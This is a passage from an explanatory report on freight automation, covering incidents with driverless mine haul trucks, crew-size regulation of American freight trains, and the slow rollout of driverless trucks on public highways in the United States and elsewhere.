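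A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen showing the truck's path but did not realise in time that the truck was going to turn. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop before hitting it. The truck was badly damaged.

The regulator listed poor change management as a contributing cause because the mine had no adequate process for adding roads to the control system. Evidence from the 2024 AutoHaul collision suggests a similar weakness.

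The screens in crewed vehicles help only if drivers read them correctly. In June 2019 a water cart stopped 3 m from a truck at an intersection. A floodlight was shining into the driver's face, and the driver had misread the truck's position on the display. In another near miss, a driver was distracted by looking down at a screen mounted between the front seats and didn't notice a truck until the vehicles were about 4 m apart.

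Familiarity may create a different danger, because drivers who trust a truck to stop would be at risk on a wet road. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 m from a truck that had braked to avoid it. The driver did not stop or report the incident, and staff discovered it only when they replayed the truck's recording. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop.

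### Wet roads

On 16 March 2019, during heavy rain, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine slid into the path of a loaded one. Western Australia's director of mine safety attributed the collision to a loss of traction, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. BHP blamed a fast-moving weather system. Nobody was in either truck, but a light vehicle could have been in the same place. The mine had used only driverless trucks since November 2017, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*.

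Mines spray their roads to keep down dust, and this can make them slippery, as rain does. In July 2017 a truck going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h lost traction on a road that had probably received too much water. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its planned path, braked hard and slid into the bank at the roadside. The engineers found that the truck had "operated as designed".

Weak braking matters most on a descent, as it does for an ore train. The table compares a truck travelling at 40 km/h on dry and wet roads, using assumed braking rates.

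| Road surface | Deceleration on level ground | Stopping distance, level | Stopping distance, 10% descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2.0 m/s² | 31 m | 61 m |
| Wet | 1.2 m/s² | 51 m | 280 m |

On a 10% slope, gravity takes away almost 1 m/s² of deceleration.

The driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not recognise a wet road, and relied on traction controls and on people to set lower speed limits for the affected roads. An experienced driver would see the wet surface and slow down, and might warn other drivers by radio. Wet-road slides made up 27% of the trucks' incidents in the research that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite.

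This gives controllers a heavy workload. One controller interviewed for that research was responsible for about 25 trucks on average and described the work as "relentless". If rain starts in one part of the mine, the controller may need someone in the pit to report it before setting a lower speed, while still attending to the other trucks.

### Lost radio contact

Stopping trucks when the radio fails is a sensible precaution, but sudden braking on a wet road can cause a slide. At Jimblebar, trucks that lost the network often left their lanes as they stopped. The system must also get the trucks moving again safely after contact returns.

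That second stage went wrong at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine on 11 February 2019. A reversing driverless truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, the truck's laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but it then reversed into the parked truck. CIO reported that no people or crewed vehicles were involved and quoted the chief executive as saying that the collision was not the result of "any failure of the autonomous system".

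Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree, pointing to some kind of communications error between the truck and the control room. The disagreement is partly about whether the radio link counts as part of the system. The software that steers the truck may have worked correctly, but a mine cannot run the truck without the link.

A similar accident happened with a person nearby at a coal mine in Queensland. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that a truck waiting beside an excavator began reversing after communications returned and hit the excavator. The operator could not move the excavator's arm out of the way in time. No one was injured, and the state's mines inspectorate told mine managers to review how they restart trucks after an outage.

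On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a Western Australian mine stopped working, which halted two trucks but caused no damage. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes what happened when the mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually.

Staff believed that crewed vehicles had also lost contact, and deactivated the light vehicles in the control system. This removed the protective zones around them, which had been keeping the trucks stationary, and the trucks started operating again. One moved as an operator entered the cab, and the operator braked and switched it to manual. The other sounded its horn and drove forward just as a second operator was about to climb aboard, and that operator stepped clear.

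Lights on the trucks showed that they were not safe to approach, but the operators did not notice them. The trucks could not detect a person about to board. Earlier communication problems may also have made staff less wary. The 2024 train collision also happened during a recovery.

Recovering a stopped truck can be dangerous even when done correctly. In October 2018 a worker restarted one and drove it manually up a ramp, into the path of a passing driverless truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab showed this. As in BHP's 2018 runaway, the danger came from components that each worked as designed.

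### Road trains at Onslow

Mineral Resources has tried to use driverless trucks outside its mines. Its Onslow Iron project carries ore to the Port of Ashburton along a private road about 150 km long, using road trains, which are trucks that pull several trailers. In 2023 the company planned to run 120 driverless road trains, each carrying 330 tonnes, with a team in Onslow supervising them, according to *driverless road trains to be deployed in West Pilbara*.

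*MinRes pauses Onslow road truckers after latest crash*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, says a loaded truck must leave about every five minutes for the project to meet its shipping targets. That fits the project's capacity of 35 million tonnes a year, which would require about 106,000 loads of 330 tonnes. An AutoHaul train carries as much ore as 85 of these road trains.

On 17 March 2025 the two rear trailers of a road train tipped onto their sides, the sixth such incident since August 2024, according to *MinRes smashed again as another road train turns over*. The prime mover and front trailer stayed upright, and the operator aboard was not hurt, Daily Cargo News reported. The road train was therefore not driverless, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that those in the earlier five incidents were.

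WorkSafe WA issued the company a notice the next day about the risks of its road trains, and the company closed the road, according to Argus Media's *Mineral Resources shuts Australian iron ore haul road* (2025). It declined to say what the notice required. Contractors carried ore by other routes in the meantime. *Mineral Resources resumes haulage at Onslow Iron project* reported that haulage on the road resumed on 21 March, after discussions with WorkSafe about controlling the risks.

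The condition of the road is the most obvious possible cause. One report called it flood-damaged, while *MinRes completes Onslow haul road upgrades* (Webb, 2025) described problems with the sealed surface that high temperatures had made worse. MinRes finished repairing and upgrading the road in September 2025, which allowed trucks to return to normal speeds. It had expected to finish in early 2026.

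If the road had carried its full planned traffic from August 2024 to mid-March 2025, the trucks would have covered about 20 million km, with about one rollover every 3 million km. The project was still building up to full production, so the actual rate was probably higher. These accidents involved crewed road trains on a poor road, so they are not evidence against automation.

Progress towards removing the drivers is less clear. In December 2023 the company announced that it had handed the first road train to the technology firm Hexagon for conversion (Mineral Resources' *Major milestone for world-first fully autonomous road trains* (2023)). As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced regular ore haulage with empty cabs.

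A driverless road train would face the same road conditions. Satellite positioning can keep the prime mover in its lane, but it cannot detect a soft edge or a failing surface. In the March 2025 accident, the rear trailers tipped while the front of the vehicle stayed upright. The company would need good road inspections, and probably sensors on the trailers, before it could rely on the truck to slow down in time.

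## Why most freight railways still carry crews

BHP, Fortescue and Roy Hill haul iron ore across the same remote country as Rio Tinto, on private railways with similar trains. As of December 2026, none appears to have announced that it will take drivers off its main line, and for BHP, at least, the reason is financial. In the United States, federal rules generally require two people on a freight train, and in Europe many companies share the same tracks.

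### Rio Tinto's neighbours

BHP's chief executive, Mike Henry, said in MQWorld that the company had considered driverless trains and decided against them "for now". The proposal had to compete with other projects for funding, and he said "the financial case just isn't there". BHP did pay for driverless trucks at Jimblebar, so it is not opposed to automation in general.

Rio Tinto's spending of US$940 million shows why the return can look poor. Spread over 20 years at an 8% cost of capital, it comes to about US$96 million a year, or 29 cents a tonne on 330 million tonnes of ore. That is nearly 15% of the $2 a tonne that one analyst gave as the cost of rail. The 250 drivers assumed earlier would cost A$50 million (roughly US$33 million) a year, so removing all of them would recover only about a third of the annual cost. The rest has to come mainly from moving more ore, so a company whose mines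 or port limit its output would gain much less.

Roy Hill has even less to gain from driverless trains. Rio Tinto's main argument for AutoHaul was that trains would no longer stop to change drivers, but one driver can already complete Roy Hill's trip within a shift. Its single line to Port Hedland is 344 km long, which takes under six hours at an average of 60 km/h. Roy Hill has automated its mine trucks instead. Fortescue had no plans for driverless trains in 2016 and does not appear to have announced any since.

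Rio Tinto does not appear to have licensed AutoHaul to another railway. Other companies can buy much of the technology from its suppliers, but they would still have to survey their own lines, refit their own trains and make their own safety argument.

### The American two-person rule

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the background section of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Today an engineer drives the train, and a conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the wagons, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The large American railroads are still arguing about going from two people to one, which Rio Tinto did before it automated its trains with AutoHaul.

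The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set the first federal minimum crew size in its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, which it issued in April 2024 and which took effect that June. The rule requires two people by default but exempts some operations, including certain loading and dumping work and trains that a worker drives by remote control. Other freight railroads can reduce the crew to one person in the ways shown below. Class I railroads are the largest, Class II are regional and Class III are short local lines.

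| Railroad | Cargo | Route to a one-person crew |
|---|---|---|
| Class II or III, already running one-person trains for two years | Any, including hazardous materials if already carried | Notify FRA |
| Class II or III, starting a new one-person operation | No hazardous materials | Notify FRA |
| Class II or III, starting a new one-person operation | Hazardous materials | Obtain FRA's approval |
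| Class I | Any | Obtain FRA's approval |

A railroad that only has to notify FRA must still adopt safety rules for one-person trains and fit an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer does not respond. A railroad that needs approval must also submit a detailed risk assessment. FRA takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition.

To win approval, the railroad must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. This test is harder than Australia's in one respect, because an American railroad cannot use the cost of a conductor to justify even a small increase in risk. In Australia, Rio Tinto could argue that a driver would cost far more than the safety benefit justified.

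All of these routes still leave one person on the train. A railroad that wanted an empty cab would presumably need FRA to waive the crew rule and other rules written for trains with someone on board.

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the FRA's two-person crew rule, and the court rejected all their arguments in August 2026 by two votes to one. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline misstates the result, reported that the associations were considering their options. The Biden administration issued the rule, but the Trump administration defended it in court, and the engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for doing so.

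Congress may go further and require two-person crews by statute. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which contains that requirement, to a transport funding bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The conductors' union, SMART-TD, argues in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum* that a statute is necessary because an agency can reverse its own rule. The concern is reasonable, since FRA proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and proposed another in 2022.

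Railroads and other businesses say the Railway Safety Act would cost them billions of dollars and raise consumer prices, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

### The evidence on crew size

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has never had statistics showing that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. In 2016, when it proposed requiring two-person crews, it said it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" either way, and it gave this as a reason for dropping the proposal in 2019. When it issued a two-person crew rule in 2024, it still could not put a dollar value on the benefits.

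FRA relied on other evidence. Freight trains had grown, some to nearly three miles (4.8 km) long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. FRA-sponsored research described how engineers and conductors share mental work and catch each other's mistakes. The agency also received about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour.

In a comment to FRA, a former engineer said that a small child on the track had not reacted to the horn or bell, and that his conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the locomotive. Other commenters said that a second person could help separate a stopped train to open a blocked road, or tell firefighters what the wagons contained. These accounts show that a conductor sometimes prevents harm, but not how often, and people with such stories are more likely to comment.

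The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, pointed out that FRA had not connected the rise in accidents to crew size. It had not named any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Its figures on train length came from a study covering 2008 to 2017, before it withdrew the first proposal. The majority replied that a safety agency does not have to wait for accidents, and noted that the railroads had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

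Both sides cite accidents. In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Later that year an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. Their response is evidence that extra people can help after an accident, but the trains collided even though each had at least two people on board.

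BHP's 2018 runaway is a better example for the unions, because a second crew member in the cab might have set the air brakes. But automatic equipment could also have set them, so the case supports a second safeguard more clearly than a second person.

The railroads cite a study that their trade body, the Association of American Railroads, commissioned from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. It found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer. The National Taxpayers Union, which also opposes the rule, makes the stronger claim in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews "have been operating safely". The same lack of data weakens both this claim and FRA's case.

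Better data would be hard to collect. All Class I main-line trains have at least two people on board, so any comparison has to use smaller railroads, where conditions are different. The comparison would also need many accidents. If one-person crews had 20% more accidents over the same distance, researchers would need about 430 accidents with two-person crews and 520 with one-person crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule also makes one-person trains rare, which limits the evidence that could support overturning it, although railroads that win approval to run them must send FRA safety data every year.

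Branch is more convincing on cost. FRA estimated that the rule would cost US$6.6 million over ten years, leaving out the second crew member's wages because railroads could apply for approval to run trains with one person. But its lawyers told the court they expected most trains to keep two people. At an assumed US$120,000 a year each, a thousand conductors would cost US$120 million a year.

Union members would lose jobs if crews shrank, and the railroads would save their wages. The evidence does not show whether a second person makes a modern freight train safer. It is even less useful for judging driverless trains, because the rule's supporters compare two people with one person who can get tired or ill, and neither risk applies to an automated train.

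### What American trains already automate

Positive train control is the American form of automatic train protection. FRA says it is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches set the wrong way. Federal law has required railroads to use it on some lines since the end of 2020.

Many freight locomotives also have software that controls the throttle and dynamic brake, the best known being Wabtec's Trip Optimizer and New York Air Brake's LEADER. When train protection is also running, a train on a favourable stretch of track comes close to grade 2 automation, with the engineer watching.

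FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that positive train control does not perform. It also cited outages, malfunctions and systems that failed to start. When train protection fails, a crew can often continue at reduced speed under other rules, but the same fault could stop a train with nobody on board.

### Parallel Systems' self-propelled cars

The most ambitious American freight trials also do without a locomotive. Parallel Systems, a California company, builds battery-powered rail vehicles with no cab. A pair carries one shipping container, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), and each vehicle has its own motor, sensors, radios and computer.

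The company's reasons for removing crews are almost the opposite of Rio Tinto's. One driver on a Pilbara train moves 28,000 tonnes of ore, so the wage per tonne is tiny. A two-person crew moving ten containers a short distance could easily cost more than trucks would charge. Removing the crew might let a railway win traffic it cannot carry at a profit today. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petition for Waivers of Compliance* states that the aim is to help smaller railroads compete for short hauls.

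A railroad that cannot test equipment under the existing rules can ask the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to approve a test programme and suspend particular rules for it. FRA publishes the request before deciding. Georgia Central Railway and Heart of Georgia Railroad, two short lines owned by Genesee & Wyoming, applied in August 2023, and FRA approved their programme in January 2025.

Parallel Systems' test program in Georgia has seven phases. The first used two miles (3 km) of track disconnected from the rest of the railroad's line, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous rail intermodal cars to begin testing this month*. The vehicle ran 90 miles (145 km) and passed every safety milestone, the company said in Trains' *Parallel Systems shifts into second phase of testing on G&W in Georgia*. The phase was a useful check of whether the vehicle obeyed speed limits, stayed within its authority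 and communicated properly. But by the 3/n rule, 90 miles is only enough to show that accidents happen less than once every 30 miles.

FRA must review each phase's results before the next can start, a Genesee & Wyoming spokesman said in Progressive Railroading's *G&W, Parallel Systems begin second round of autonomous vehicle tests*. This is tighter than AutoHaul's arrangement, in which ONRSR gave its main approval before the number of driverless trains grew. The second phase, in 2025, covered 30 miles (48 km) with 43 level crossings, and the railroad had to post a flagger at each one to protect road users.

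The engineers planned to measure stopping distances and check that the vehicle set off the warning equipment at crossings, according to Railway Age's *Parallel Systems First Commercial Pilot*. Crossing equipment usually relies on track circuits, and a short, light vehicle may make poorer contact with the rails than a train. With flaggers present, engineers could discover a failure to trigger the warnings without putting motorists at risk. But this phase could not show how safe the crossings would be without flaggers.

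### Europe and China

European companies have tested automatic freight trains, but mostly with staff on board. In 2018 Alstom and the Dutch track manager ProRail ran a freight locomotive automatically for about 100 km on the Betuweroute, the freight line between Rotterdam and Germany. A driver was in the cab, so this was grade 2. In 2022 Alstom, ProRail and the freight operator Lineas demonstrated a shunting locomotive at Breda that could start, stop, couple to wagons and respond to obstacles by itself. They described it as grade 4, but staff stayed on board during the tests.

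Shunting is an attractive place to start automating because the locomotives move slowly and can stop in a short distance, so their sensors do not need a long range. AutoHaul instead started on the main line and left the yards to drivers.

A European main-line freight train may cross several countries, each with a different track owner, and its driving equipment has to work on all of their networks. Europe has not yet agreed on requirements for unattended running, so locomotives equipped for it today might not meet the final standard.

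China's heavy-haul coal railways resemble the Pilbara more closely. The Shuohuang line, which takes coal to a port on the Bohai Sea, has run trains of about 10,000 tonnes under automatic control. A driver stays in the cab and can take over, as in AutoHaul's attended operation. The railway benefits from smoother and more consistent driving, but must pay for both the driver and the software.

### The conditions that matter

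| Condition | Rio Tinto | Large American railroads | Shared European lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the track and trains | One company | Mostly one company, but wagons and locomotives move between railroads | Usually different companies |
| Other traffic | No passenger trains | Mixed freight, and passenger trains on many lines | Passenger and freight trains |
| Make-up of trains | Nearly identical | Varies from train to train | Varies, and staff couple most wagons by hand |
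| Surroundings | Few towns | Many towns and cities | Many towns and cities |
| Who pays for signalling | Rio Tinto | Usually the railroad | The track manager pays for trackside equipment, train operators for their locomotives |

Level crossings are probably the greatest physical obstacle to running freight trains without crews. Rio Tinto's AutoHaul track has one active crossing about every 36 km, or one every 16 km if passive crossings that are closed to the public are included. The Georgia test line has one every 1.1 km. If scanners, cameras and barriers cost US$500,000 per crossing, equipping the line's 30 miles (48 km) would cost more than US$21 million, a great deal for a rural short line. A railway could close some crossings or build bridges, but it would need the agreement of local governments and landowners.

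A breakdown also does more harm in a populated area. A three-mile train stopped on the Georgia line would block about four crossings until someone separated the wagons or moved the train. In the Pilbara a response team can take hours to arrive, and the main loss is delayed ore. In an American town a similar wait could hold up an ambulance, and the wagons might contain chlorine or crude oil.

Trains are harder to automate when their makeup varies. An American train may have loaded wagons behind empty ones, with locomotives at the front, middle and rear, and the next train may be quite different. Driving software can calculate coupling forces for such trains, but it needs accurate data on every wagon, and engineers have to test many more combinations.

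Track ownership does less to explain why freight trains still carry crews in the United States than in Europe. Large American railroads own most of their track and would keep much of what they saved on crews, as Rio Tinto does, but they must follow the federal rule on crew sizes and, in many cases, union agreements that also set them. In Europe, the track manager might have to pay for detection equipment while freight companies saved on drivers. If ten companies equally shared a saving of €10 million a year, each would gain only €1 million, and none might be willing to pay for equipping the line.

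BHP meets nearly all the physical conditions but still decided driverless trains were not worth the money. They would be easier to justify on a new mine railway, because its owner could buy suitable locomotives, brakes and signalling from the start instead of refitting a busy railway as Rio Tinto did.

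## Why driverless trucks on public roads came later

A truck driver on an American highway moves about 20 tonnes of freight at a time, so removing the driver saves far more per tonne than it does on an ore train. Yet regular driverless freight on public highways began only in May 2025, 17 years after mines started using driverless trucks commercially and nearly seven years after AutoHaul's first delivery.

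### Aurora's launch and the return of the observer

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving software and sensors, started the service between Dallas and Houston. Aurora (2025) called it the first commercial self-driving service with heavy trucks on public roads. When the company announced it on 1 May, its system had driven 1,200 miles (1,900 km) without a driver.

A couple of weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the cab. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had asked for observers to return. In its *AUR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Aurora said it had added a "front seat observer" because of prototype parts in its partner's vehicle. Aurora had closed its safety case before the launch, meaning it considered the argument and evidence complete, but the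 truck's manufacturer evidently wanted more caution.

Aurora continued to count the distance as driverless. Its total passed 100,000 miles in early October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By June 2026 the total was about 440,000 miles (710,000 km).

Almost all of that distance was probably run with an observer on board. Aurora began with one truck. If it drove 500 miles a day for the two weeks before the observer returned, it would have raised the original 1,200 miles to 8,200, about 2% of the June 2026 total. How much this matters depends on whether observers could intervene and how often they did.

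Aurora got around Paccar's request by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International. It hired Roush Industries to fit them with Aurora's second-generation equipment. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that these trucks went into service in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. They started on the Dallas–Houston route, and Aurora plans to use them on all ten of its driverless routes across the southern states.

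At the end of July, Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only "a handful" of them new Internationals. Most of the 25 presumably still carried someone, because Paccar's chief executive had just said the company was not yet planning to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Aurora expected to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

The company hopes to save time on its longer routes. Fort Worth to El Paso is 600 miles (970 km), and Fort Worth to Phoenix is roughly 1,000. At 65 mph the Phoenix run takes more than 15 hours, but federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Rio Tinto likewise wanted to stop losing time to driver changes.

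Aurora (2026) reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over its driverless miles. This count excludes any collisions that the company blames on someone else.

### Oilfield roads and the next launches

Kodiak, a Californian company, first moved its trucks from interstate routes to off-highway hauling of frac sand, which oil companies pump into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes this as a good business with about 35 trucks.

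Its driverless trucks run on private oilfield roads in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Traffic there is light and comes mostly from companies working in the field, much as on the private haul road at Onslow. Aurora has announced a plan to carry frac sand in the same region, but on public roads and highways.

Kodiak is now returning to the highway. In September 2026 it said its safety case for long-haul driving was 93% complete and that it would start commercial service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The percentage is hard to interpret from outside. If it counts finished items, the remaining 7% could include the hardest ones.

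| Company | Where | Position in the second half of 2026 | Person on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, older trucks | Southern US highways | Most of the 25 trucks operating in July | Observer |
| Aurora, new International trucks | Starting with Dallas–Houston | In service since July | Nobody |
| Kodiak, frac sand | Private oilfield roads | In commercial service | Nobody |
| Kodiak, long haul | Highways | Launch planned by the end of 2026 | – |
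| Volvo Autonomous Solutions | Texas | Driverless running planned for early 2027 | Presumably a driver |

Volvo's service in Texas, which FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October, uses Aurora's driving system in trucks that Volvo builds for driverless use. Factory-built trucks may avoid the problem that led to observers returning to Aurora's cabs, because the manufacturer can design the brakes and steering to work without a driver from the start.

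### Who approves a driverless truck in the United States

No American agency assesses a driverless truck's whole driving system before it goes into service, as ONRSR did for AutoHaul. Three sets of rules apply to these trucks, and none requires a federal regulator to make that assessment.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards, but manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights. A truck that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet them without anyone assessing the software that drives it.

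States decide whether driverless trucks may operate on their roads. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. A 2025 law added a state authorisation for commercial operators, which relies mainly on their own statements that they meet the requirements.

California was much slower, and did not open its automated vehicle programme to trucks over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) until 2026. Companies must first test with a driver on board, as Rio Tinto did with attended operation. Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The defendant is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

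The third set of rules comes from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies and their drivers. Many of its rules are written for trucks with a person in the cab. A company that cannot comply must ask for a temporary waiver or an exemption of up to five years.

The US Department of Transportation wants to replace this arrangement with rules written for driverless trucks. In its September 2026 strategy, the department plans these rules along with federal safety standards and freight corridors that cross state lines, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes the strategy as a path from limited to broader deployments. The strategy does not change the law, so the department still has to propose and adopt the rules.

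### Warning triangles

The best-known rule written for drivers concerns breakdowns, and a truck with nobody on board cannot comply with it. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or light flares at specified distances.

Developers proposed flashing amber beacons mounted high on each side of the cab. The decision took three years.

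| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Waymo, which then also had a truck programme, and Aurora ask for an exemption |
| December 2024 | FMCSA refuses |
| May 2025 | Aurora starts its Texas service without the exemption |
| October 2025 | A three-month waiver for Aurora begins |
| April 2026 | FMCSA grants another waiver and asks for comments on a five-year exemption |
| October 2026 | FMCSA grants the exemption |

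FMCSA refused the first exemption request because the companies had not provided enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. An applicant must show that the alternative would probably be at least as safe as following the rule. The later waivers had conditions. FMCSA (2026) described the April one as "limited", and operators had to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on.

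Aurora's evidence for the five-year exemption appears in FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). The evidence included two studies from 2022, one by Aurora and one that Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to do. The newer evidence came from the first waiver, under which 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles in three months. They used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total and had no collisions while stopped with them on.

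Ten hours amounts to only about 20 stops if the average stop lasted half an hour. By the 3/n rule, 20 stops without a collision show only that the chance of a collision is below about 15% per stop. The experience was better evidence that the lights worked reliably than that they warned other drivers as well as triangles do.

About 70% of the 500,000 miles must have come from trucks with a driver, since Aurora's driverless total rose by only about 150,000 miles over roughly the same period.

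Triangles can blow over, and someone has to walk along a busy road to place them. But a triangle can stand well behind the truck, while a cab beacon is at the front of a vehicle that may be 20 m long. This matters most when the truck is just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill, where the rule requires drivers to take account of the obstructed view. An approaching motorist might see a triangle on the near side of the crest before seeing a light beyond it.

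The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, questioned the safety of the beacons (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

Beacons only warn other traffic, so somebody still has to go to the truck. When a tyre bursts, Aurora sends out an employee, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). As its fleet spreads over ten long routes, Aurora will need response teams much like Rio Tinto's, but its teams will work beside fast traffic.

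### Australia, China and Europe

Australia has far less driverless freight on public roads than in its mines. Its road laws are written for human drivers, and a company needs a state permit or exemption to run a trial. Mines avoid much of this regulation because their haul roads are private. Australian governments have been preparing a national law for automated vehicles.

In China, local authorities issue permits for tests on particular roads. Some companies have tried convoys in which a driver in the first truck leads several automated ones, which makes the automated trucks' task easier. Others began on closed sites. Paxton cites Westwell, a Shanghai company that builds autonomous trucks for ports, as an example.

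European countries require type approval, so an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. This is much closer to rail practice than American self-certification is. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, with a technical supervisor who can work remotely. In Sweden, Einride has run cabless electric trucks on short fixed routes, with remote operators ready to help.

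### Rail and road compared

| | AutoHaul | Driverless truck on an American highway |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The rails steer the train | Software steers, changes lanes and controls a trailer |
| Right of way | The system reserves track for each train | The truck shares the road and must give way |
| Access by others | Mainly at level crossings and worksites | Other motorists, roadworks, emergency vehicles and sometimes pedestrians |
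| Stopping safely | The train can usually stop where it is, and train protection keeps others away | A truck stopped in a lane is a hazard, so it should reach the shoulder |
| Ownership | Rio Tinto owns the track, trains and ore | Governments own most roads, and the developer, truck maker and haulier are usually separate |
| Prior approval | ONRSR approved driverless running in stages | Manufacturers certify vehicles, states set conditions, and FMCSA grants exemptions |
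| Independent assessment | An assessor reported on the safety argument | No general federal requirement |
| Published data | Occasional totals of distance, and no official accident rate | Company mileage and collision claims, and crash reports to NHTSA |

The factors in the second and fourth rows account for most of the difference in difficulty. An ore train takes much longer to stop than a truck, but the signalling has already reserved its track. A truck on a public road must detect and recognise anything in its way early enough to avoid it.

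At 65 mph (105 km/h), a truck that slows at an assumed 4 m/s² takes about 106 m to stop. If the software needs half a second to react, that adds 15 m. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the total rises to about 225 m. To stop in time, the system has to distinguish a shredded tyre from a shadow at that distance, day or night. Braking hard for every shadow would be dangerous because the vehicle behind might not stop in time.

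Unlike a train, a truck can avoid some collisions by steering when braking would not be enough. But its software must first check that the next lane is clear and that a sudden swerve will not roll the trailer. A slide presentation by Aurora (2026) for the California Transportation Commission shows its system detecting a pedestrian at night, making way for emergency vehicles and driving through a construction zone, tasks unlike any that AutoHaul's software performs when driving on the main line.

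### Did regulation hold trucks back?

If regulation was the main cause of the delay, driverless trucks should have appeared first wherever the law allowed them, but if the main cause was the difficulty of driving, they should have appeared first on simple, controlled routes, even under strict rules.

Texas is the best test of whether regulation delayed driverless trucks. The state allowed driverless vehicles in 2017, but Aurora did not start its service there until 2025. It did so five months after FMCSA refused an exemption that would have let it use warning beacons instead of roadside triangles, so the triangle rule did not prevent a small service from starting. Within weeks, a truck manufacturer, not a regulator, asked Aurora to put people back in the cab.

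AutoHaul, by contrast, needed a regulator's approval at each stage, yet it started years before Aurora. Its delays came mainly from refitting trains and late software.

The failures of other truck developers also suggest that the task was hard. Paxton lists Starsky Robotics and Locomation, which shut down; Embark, which another company bought after its shares collapsed; and TuSimple, which retreated from the United States. Uber and Waymo both started truck programmes and abandoned them. Waymo's decision is especially informative because the company went on to run a large driverless taxi service, so it had the expertise and experience with regulators. Money and business strategy also played a part in these failures, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between Texas and the Pilbara.

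Paxton argues that highway driving is harder to automate than it seems to human drivers. Most of it is monotonous, but a developer has to prevent the rare failure, which is more likely to kill someone at highway speed. For example, Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

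Aurora's losses also suggest that the technology was not ready. The company lost US$816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and another US$492 million in the first half of 2026. That is about US$1.3 billion in 18 months, compared with the US$940 million Rio Tinto had approved for the whole of AutoHaul by 2018. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora spent US$211 million on research and development and had revenue of US$2 million. Most of that spending would have been unnecessary if Aurora had only needed permission.

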